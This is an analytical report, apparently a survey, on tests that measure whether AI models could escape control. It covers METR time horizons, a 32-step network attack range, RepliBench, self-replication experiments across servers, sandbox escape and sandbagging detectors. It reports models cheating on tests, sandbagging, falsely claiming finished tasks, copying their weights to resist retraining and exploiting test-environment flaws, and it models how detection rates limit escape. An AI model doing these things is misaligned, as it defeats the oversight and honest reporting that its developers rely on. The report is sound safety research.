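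In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This does not establish that a model had crossed the automated research threshold. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it looks more like a management decision than the automatic result of a test.

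### How far below the danger a threshold must sit

A threshold set exactly at the dangerous level would give its warning too late. The developer needs time to notice that a model has crossed it and more time to put precautions in place, and models keep improving meanwhile. If a capability doubles every *T* months, the warning time between a threshold *W* and the dangerous level *D* is

*T* × log₂(*D*/*W*)

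Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, and the developer sets its threshold at 40 hours. The length of tasks the model can complete must then double twice between the threshold and the danger point. This gives the developer 14 months at seven months per doubling, the average since 2019 that Bengio and colleagues cite, or eight months at four months per doubling.

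If the developer tests every six months and needs another six to prepare, it could use up 12 months. That fits within the 14 months available with seven-month doublings, but not the eight available with four-month doublings. If weak elicitation brings out only half of what the model can do, the developer loses one doubling's worth of time, and neither case leaves enough. To have enough time despite weak elicitation, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 24 hours of work with seven-month doublings, or ten hours with four-month doublings.

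Nobody knows *D*, and progress may come in jumps. The calculation still shows why a threshold that was sensible when progress was slow can become useless when progress speeds up. A very low threshold imposes burdensome precautions on harmless models, and people may stop taking the warnings seriously. Lighter responses, such as more frequent tests and tighter permissions, suit an early threshold better than a halt to development.

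Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks late by this standard. By the time AI progress has doubled in speed, a developer has half as much warning time left. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions. Good ones may be hard to find because, according to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't show how much further they have to go.

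In its assessment, METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, which suggests that the margin for them may be short. METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026, so much of the margin could disappear before then.

Slowing development widens the margin, but a short delay widens it only a little. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading US companies. If the doubling time is four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling.

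## Testing long-horizon planning

How much warning a threshold gives depends on how long a task AI agents can complete and how fast that length is growing. Most of the evidence on both comes from METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

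METR starts by timing people as they complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, combined three collections of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions as the model and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long.

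A task counts as long only if it is hard to split into shorter ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, can count as a task of many hours.

METR then connects the model to a set of tools and runs it on every task, now usually six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original study. Software scores most runs automatically, and people check the ones that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time, *H* the 50% horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

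1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

When *t* equals *H*, the fraction is one half, which is why METR reads the horizon off the curve at 50%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of *t*, doubling *t* from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from 10 hours to 20.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never have worked for five hours.

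### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27. For the formula to give 80%, (*t*/*H*)ᵏ has to equal one quarter, so

*k* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

This is a shallow curve. The model's predicted success rate is still about 43% on an eight-hour task, but it reaches 90% only on tasks of seven minutes or less. If the curve were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be about 88 minutes.

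Some fairly short tasks seem to be beyond a model that can do much longer ones, and this probably explains many of the failures. If agents failed only because they had a small, constant chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. The real figure is less than a third of that, so many of the failures must have another cause. METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

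The success rate that matters for loss of control depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that must complete ten steps without a mistake, with an 80% chance of success at each, would succeed about 11% of the time. If it could retry the whole plan freely, a 50% chance of success would be more than enough, because at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Secret plans are usually closer to the first case, because a failed attempt may alert people. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

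### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 to 320 minutes. The table gives results from the larger suite.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
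| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The January figures for recent models are a little too high. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

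The estimated rate of growth depends on the starting date. In the January analysis, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress probably sped up, but part of the change may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the two-to-30-minute range, so its successors' horizons could double several times with a fairly small improvement.

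### Why METR distrusts its longest measurements

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until autumn 2026. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR timed people on five of them and estimated how long people would take on the other 26. By early 2026 the models had nearly saturated the suite, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

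When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, is longer than any task in the data. The estimate then depends on how steeply the model's success rate is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be about 171 hours with a curve as shallow as that of Claude Opus 4.5, but about 52 hours with a curve twice as steep. There are too few of the longest tasks to determine which curve is right, so METR could responsibly claim only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours".

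GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure, because METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested with the same basic tools. Counting the attempts where it cheated as failures, as METR usually does, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

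The human times are also uncertain. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst recalculated the results to allow for this kind of uncertainty. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

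An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. A bias that grows with task length could still distort the trend, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. The analyst couldn't check whether this happened.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new suite that adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled a little over nine times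 since GPT-4, or once every four and a half months on average, so the new figure fits a trend that is still speeding up slightly. However, most of the human times in the new suite are still estimates, which is one of the main weaknesses of METR's measurements.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, as in coding and maths, and this is harder when success is vague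 or takes months to confirm. The results are weak evidence of how quickly the gap will close because there are only a few judgement tasks.

This gap matters for planning because an AI that spent several weeks trying to escape control would have to choose between courses of action long before learning which was right, as a scientist does when choosing a research direction.

### Success on a company's own work

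METR's suite consists of tasks testers prepared in advance. OpenAI has published success rates on work its own researchers gave to agents, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in the figures published in November, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of request. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a model's training, but on only 29% of requests to build environments for training or testing a model.

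A METR-style curve fitted to these figures, with only two points for each date, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the later data. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents apparently became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. These estimates are fragile because the 80% horizons are well below the length of the shortest task in the data, and the researchers may have delegated harder work as the models improved.

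The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks such data show that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% horizon on real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. METR did not measure those horizons; other analysts inferred them from the models' scores on a general capability index.

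Part of the gap comes from differences in whose working time is measured. Naam accepts that an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders whom METR times. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would still be large, at three to four times. His criticism is valid against anyone who reads "a working week" as a week of an experienced employee's output. It is weaker against the trend, since OpenAI's 50% horizon also seems to have more than doubled within the year.

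### Attacking a network over 32 steps

A time horizon combines results from many separate tasks, while other tests follow one long operation to see where the agent fails. The UK AI Security Institute built a cyber range, a simulated company network, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and take over the whole system. Most steps depend on earlier ones, so the tester can measure how far the agent got instead of recording only success or failure.

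With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, taking over the network in three of ten attempts. Its average of 22 steps can obscure this important result because it also counts the seven attempts that stopped partway.

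These scores depend heavily on the token budget. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. It reported again in July 2026 that larger budgets change the capability it measures. An agent with more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more dead ends, without any extra skill from the person running it. A model that misses a threshold when its developer tests it with 10 million tokens may therefore pass it when a customer uses 100 million.

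The range is easier than a real company network in one important way, because it has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, an agent that tried hundreds of passwords in a minute would probably lose its access.

### Running a business or a game for days

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep doing simple things well for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, and throughout it the agent has to remember what it ordered and notice when sales change.

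In the first published results, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, much more than the one person who tried the test. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had some runs that broke down. Typically the agent misread a delivery date, tried to sell goods that had not arrived, and then followed an irrelevant explanation instead of checking its stock. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the agent running out of working memory, so a bigger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Newer models do much better at long tasks generally, but the 80% horizon reveals the same problem, that a model with a good average can still do badly on some runs.

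Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour run of the computer game Minecraft organised by the testing company Vals AI. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system. Then an explosion destroyed its stored equipment and the bed that marked its restart point, and for several hours it did almost nothing but farm potatoes. Vals AI wrote that the model "appeared defeated", but the record supports only the more modest reading that the setback left it without a workable plan. A single run can't show how often this happens.

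Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI agents lacked the capability for sustained autonomous operation. Given these results, that conclusion now looks out of date for technical work with a clear goal. Within two months a model had completed a 32-step attack unaided, and by November agents could finish some week-long tasks. The conclusion has held up better for open-ended activity, where agents can still stall for hours after one piece of bad luck. None of these tests shows an agent pursuing its own plan for weeks among people who could interfere.

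### What well-specified tasks leave out

METR chooses well-specified tasks, which have a fixed goal and a clear test of success, so that the comparison with people is fair and software can score the results. It acknowledges that these tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. In its earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they performed substantially worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when software checked it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

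Goals also change during long projects. A manager might cancel a feature after three days, or a new regulation might make half of a plan illegal. The agent then has to decide which finished work is still useful, and a task with a fixed scoring rule doesn't test this.

Tests of long-horizon planning also omit or simulate other people's reactions. A supplier in a business simulation may haggle, but it is unlikely to grow suspicious of a customer over several months or discuss that customer with other suppliers. An agent trying to escape might need to persuade someone to approve a payment or overlook a strange log entry, and what that person did next would depend on everything the agent had already done.

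An active defender makes the biggest difference. Suppose an agent could complete the 32-step attack every time on an undefended network. If a defender had a 3% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, the agent would finish about 38% of the time (0.97³²). At 10% per step, it would finish about 3% of the time. A careful agent could lower its chance of being caught by moving slowly or choosing quieter methods, but it would then need to plan around what the defender might see, a skill that earns it nothing on the undefended range.

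This would be fairly easy to measure. Testers could run the same range with and without human defenders, keep the computing budget fixed, and report how many fewer steps the agent completes against defenders. The defended runs would cost more because skilled defenders are expensive and a long attack may occupy them for days.

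## Testing resource acquisition and self-replication

An agent that left its developer's computers would need other computers to run on, and money or stolen access to keep using them. Testers check whether models can get these things, copy themselves to a new machine and keep the copy running. In 2026, some models completed most of these steps in a laboratory, on machines that researchers had made easy to take over.

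### The four stages in RepliBench

The broadest test is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. AISI worked backwards from a successful escape to the abilities it would require, and arrived at four stages. It tests these with 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks.

| Stage | What success means | What the test simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | The agent copies a model's parameters (its weights) to an outside server despite security measures of varying strength | The testers choose the defences, and the strongest may be weaker than a leading developer's |
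| Obtaining computing power | The agent raises money, or opens an account with a cloud company and rents a suitable machine | Many of the websites, payment services and people are simulations |
| Replicating onto it | The agent installs the weights and its own software on new machines, and the copy can do the same | Everything happens inside an isolated test network |
| Persisting there | The agent keeps its access and stays out of human control for a long time | One task only asks for a system that controls several machines, built to a fixed specification |

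The institute tested seven models in the first round. They were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing a machine on a cloud company's website or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they struggled to get past realistic defences around the weights and to set up copies that would last, and all failed the identity check.

The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous because ten tries can turn a small chance of success per try into an even chance overall.

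AISI claims that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but not that a model that can do them all would succeed at replicating. The first claim depends on the models trying their best, and some didn't, so a low score may partly reflect unwillingness. Some models reported finishing a task when they had taken no action, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

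### From under 5% to over 60%

In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are averages over ten attempts, which is a stricter measure than whether a model succeeds at least once in ten. The trend excludes the other nine evaluations, so the rate on the full set could be quite different.

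The strongest models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at replicating and persisting. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

The UK AI Security Institute's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no announcement of newer RepliBench results. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from other tests.

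### Why an average success rate misleads

A 60% average sounds as if models can replicate more often than not. But an agent has to get through all four stages. If each stage has a 60% chance of success and the stages are independent, the chance of completing the chain is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

The average also doesn't show which stages are weak. An agent with a 90% chance at each of the first two stages and 30% at each of the last two has the same 60% average, but it completes the chain only about 7% of the time. These success rates are closer to the uneven pattern the institute found.

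If the agent gets two attempts at each stage, its chance of passing a stage rises to 84%, and its chance of completing the chain rises to about 50%. With three attempts per stage, its chance of completing the chain is 77%.

Detection pushes it back down. Suppose the agent can retry as often as it likes, but each failure carries a chance *c* that someone notices and shuts it down for good. If *s* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of completing all four stages is

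(*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*))⁴

With *s* at 60%, an agent that nobody ever notices always completes the chain eventually. If people notice a quarter of its failures, it completes the chain 54% of the time. If they notice half, the figure is 32%, and if they notice every failure, it is back to 13%. It can fall further, because people may also notice a success, such as a large unexplained transfer of files. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous self-replication is today is over *c*, the share of failures that people notice, which RepliBench does not measure.

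The stages are probably not independent. A model that is good at setting up servers will tend to do well at both replicating and persisting, so the chain is more likely to succeed than multiplying the stages' success rates suggests. For an open-weight model, the first stage hardly exists, since anyone can download the weights. With three independent stages at 60% each, the chain succeeds about 22% of the time.

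*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, combines five tasks into one overall score, which has the same weakness as an average. Its results also pointed to significant obstacles to persistent self-replication.

### Full replication in the laboratory

The alternative is to test the whole sequence in one run. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University did this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and reported success in 70% of attempts. However, they gave the agent direct access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, required the agent to break into the target machine first.

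The researchers told the agent which server to attack and instructed it to take the login details and install a full copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model work as an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table shows how far some of the models got, excluding runs in which they refused.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
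|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models could already break into this easy target in 2025, so all of their improvement came in the later steps, where the UK AI Security Institute found models weakest in summer 2025. OpenAI's models improved too, from no working copies with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

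The Qwen3.5-122B results illustrate the chain problem. The researchers recorded nine steps. On average, 85% of the runs that reached a step passed it, but only nine of 47 runs completed the whole sequence. The largest drop came when the agent handed over to a second agent, which the researchers had added to keep the first from running out of working memory. A better set-up might therefore have raised the success rate without any change to the model.

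Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it makes some success rates much higher. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in about 15% of all runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time, and its rate falls from 19% to 7% when refusals are counted.

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because they run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights. Their results are therefore also not quite self-replication. To copy itself, a Claude model would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, and this test did not include that step.

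The open-weight models copied themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B running on a server in Canada. It broke into a machine in the US and started a copy there. That copy attacked a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland attacked one in India. The chain ran for two hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it.

### What help the models had

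Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were much easier than real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a real website would rarely keep them. Each also had the expensive graphics processors that a language model needs, so the agent didn't have to search for a machine that had them. The researchers think finding one would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

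Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical of the earlier Fudan result. They contrast it with RepliBench, which they count as evidence that models fell short of what replication requires, and rate the overall evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies disagree. They also object that neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while finding resources and avoiding detection.

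The objection is more convincing than the rating. The two studies hardly conflict, because an agent may be able to copy itself to a machine it already controls but be unable to rent one or pass an identity check. Uuk and colleagues assessed models up to mid-2025, so their review doesn't cover the Palisade experiments. Those experiments address only part of the objection, since the agents had to break in.

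In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI systems could not yet combine such abilities in sequence over long periods and in real environments. Three months later, the Palisade agents combined several of these abilities in sequence, but not over long periods or in real environments.

Anthropic no longer has a separate threshold for self-replication. Its original policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, according to Air and colleagues. The 2024 version made replication only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds.

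### When copies would spread

One working copy is a small problem if people can find it and switch it off. Copies spread only if each one produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If a copy attacks *n* suitable machines and succeeds on a share *s* of them, the condition is

*n* × *s* > 1

In separate tests of the second and third links of a self-replication chain, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% and 6% of the time, respectively. At a 6% success rate, a copy would have to attack at least 17 suitable machines to expect one success. At the 33% rate that Qwen3.6-27B reached on its first target, a copy would have to attack just over three.

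The time needed would probably not be enough to prevent this. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take less than a day. They compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenders, because the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions. An agent that moves more than 100 gigabytes of files and then runs a graphics processor at full power is more conspicuous than most intruders. However, such activity is normal at a company that works with AI, and the agents in the experiments did not all transfer files in the same way, so defenders have no single pattern to look for.

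The number of suitable machines is the harder limit. Few servers reachable from the internet have the right processors, and fewer still have a flaw that these models could exploit. Both limits are loosening. Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end processors, but Qwen3.6-27B needs only one and did better.

### Breaking out of a sandbox

Companies commonly run agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. An agent in a sandbox has to break out before it can acquire resources or replicate itself outside. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of a common type of sandbox. Each of its 18 scenarios has a known weakness that the testers left in deliberately. A second layer of isolation keeps models that escape the sandbox from reaching real systems.

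In early tests, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that advanced models reliably escaped sandboxes with common configuration mistakes when told to, but none solved the hardest scenarios, which would take an experienced professional one to two hours. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their runs. Many attempts cost around a dollar.

The benchmark was out of date within two months. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) added results for newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped from every scenario in at least one of five attempts. Part of this improvement may come from a computing budget 40 times as large as in the first round.

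Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of 90 runs (about 84%), with five runs on each of 18 scenarios. In the other 14 runs, it crashed the sandbox while trying to get out. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act.

The tests don't show how often a model would escape from a well-maintained system, because no one monitored the agents, the agents had no need to be stealthy, and large cloud companies generally use stronger isolation than the sandboxes tested. The results are more worrying for small developers and hobbyists, who often run agents in this kind of sandbox and make the configuration mistakes that models now exploit easily.

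Effort affected these scores as well. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before using up its budget, and it often raised the question of whether it had permission. The researchers suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but reluctance could explain some of the gap.

### Resource-seeking that nobody asked for

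In all these tests, someone told the model to replicate or escape. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although their measured ability to do so had risen twelvefold. Models do sometimes try to replicate or escape without a direct instruction in experiments that give them a reason to.

In some tests, the model's assigned task gives it a reason to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study that Air and colleagues summarise, more than half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a group of servers and put under pressure to keep a service running. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses similar scenarios in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). In one, the agent must keep a service running as demand changes. In a newer one, an automated process keeps shutting down parts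 of the service to save resources.

Engineers normally handle rising demand by starting more copies of a program, so an agent that does the same is not necessarily trying to survive. It is more useful to measure whether the agent exceeds a quota or ignores an instruction not to make copies. The laboratory includes both behaviors in its description of the risk.

In other experiments, the model learns that people plan to change or replace it. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The effect depends on the set-up. Uuk and colleagues note that related behaviour in the same study fell substantially when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. They also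 think the model may have been playing a role that the scenario suggested.

A model may also take access simply because it helps with a task. In a 2024 security exercise, OpenAI's o1 found a mistake in the test environment and used it to read files it was not supposed to reach. Marchand and colleagues also had to close four unintended escape routes while building SandboxEscapeBench. An agent that takes any available route to its goal could acquire resources in the same way, without any wish for power or survival.

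Based on experiments of this kind, the institute's researchers suggested in their RepliBench post that models' lack of ability may be the main barrier to self-replication in the real world, since models can already recognise that independence would be useful. Air and colleagues are more cautious and think that current systems may have no persistent motivation to replicate. Their view fits the laboratory evidence better, because nearly all the attempts followed a specific trigger. But it becomes less reassuring as abilities improve, since a trigger that is rare in testing may occur often across millions of uses.

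There is little direct evidence on whether models seek money or computing power for themselves. Uuk and colleagues note that the self-preservation studies they reviewed tested reactions to an immediate threat, not resource acquisition. In the real intrusions of 2026, agents gained access that nobody had given them, but these cases don't show whether agents would accumulate resources beyond what a task required.

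A test of resource acquisition would be fairly simple to design. Testers could give an agent an ordinary task with enough money and computing power to finish it, and leave more within reach. They would measure how much the agent took beyond what it needed, and repeat the test with too small a budget and with an explicit limit. An agent that took extra only when its budget was too small would probably be trying to finish the task. One that took extra with an ample budget, or hid what it had taken, would be much more concerning.

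### Barriers outside the model

The identity check that every model failed in 2025 is one barrier that doesn't depend on the model's training or the developer's safeguards. Banks and many other financial companies have to verify who their customers are, a process known as "know your customer". An agent has no legal identity, so it has to pass the check by deception, find a person to help, or use a company that doesn't verify identity.

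Like limits on an agent's permissions, this kind of barrier works even if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. It also applies to models from every developer, including open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Cloud companies can check customers again after they sign up, and close accounts with unusual activity or unpaid bills.

A copy on a rented machine can keep running only while the rent is paid. Air and colleagues estimate that a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. Ten copies would need to bring in at least $7,000 a month. An agent could earn this honestly or through fraud, but it would need to find customers or victims and receive the money without having it frozen.

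However, an agent needs only one company to accept its false identity. If each of 20 cloud companies independently had a 5% chance of accepting it, an agent that tried them all would have a 64% chance of getting an account. AISI's check was simple, and AISI expected models to do much better on it as image generation improved, so the result shows little about how well a bank's system would detect false identities in 2026. To find out, testers would need permission from banks and cloud companies to submit false applications to their real systems.

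An agent can also avoid identity checks. Models were already good at handling cryptocurrency in 2025, and some services accept it without verifying the customer. The Palisade agents paid nobody because they took over other people's machines. A person who deliberately released a self-replicating agent could rent the first server in their own name. Identity checks are therefore most useful against an agent that acts alone and has to pay for computing power, and least useful against one that steals it or has human help.

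## How far precursor tests can be trusted

A model's score on a precursor test will be too low if the tester fails to elicit its full capability or the model deliberately underperforms, and too high if the model cheats. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently than it would in real use, which can raise or lower the score. A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the developer may release the model without the precautions it needs.

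### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation is the more ordinary cause. The computing budget alone can change a score, as the 32-step network attack showed, and so can the software around the model. The UK AI Security Institute compared set-ups on SWE-bench, a public collection of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the average success rate with the best set-ups built by outside developers was almost 40% higher than that of the strongest model in a minimal set-up. A new generation of models in a minimal set-up did not match the previous generation in the best one. The institute acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

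Sandbagging would also lower a score, and a bigger budget would not necessarily correct it. The institute found that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier can sandbag subtly when told to, so any current model probably can too.

The institute has tried two kinds of detector: a monitor that reads the model's answers and written reasoning, and a probe that reads its internal activity. On small models, the probe worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a complex task with tools, both became less accurate.

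Honest mistakes may be much of the reason sandbagging is harder to detect on hard tasks. Suppose a model could solve 98% of a set of easy tasks but sandbags down to 80%. In 50 runs it would fail about ten times instead of once, which is easy to notice. Now suppose it could solve 40% of a set of hard tasks but sandbags down to 30%. It would solve about 15 in 50 runs, but an honest model with the same ability would solve 15 or fewer about one time in ten. The tester also wouldn't know that the model could solve 40%, because that is what the test is meant to measure. Dangerous capabilities usually involve hard tasks, where sandbagging is easiest to hide.

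The institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests to look for spontaneous sandbagging. By December 2025 it had found no case of a model reasoning about an intention to underperform. If the monitor caught every such case, the rule of three implies that this reasoning probably occurs in fewer than about 0.11% of transcripts. The search puts almost no limit on how often models underperform without writing down their intention.

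*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a more demanding test, in which AISI tried ten detection methods. In an auditing game, one team prepares some models that sandbag and some that don't, and another team tries to tell them apart. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but further training consistently did, and it needed only one correct demonstration of the task.

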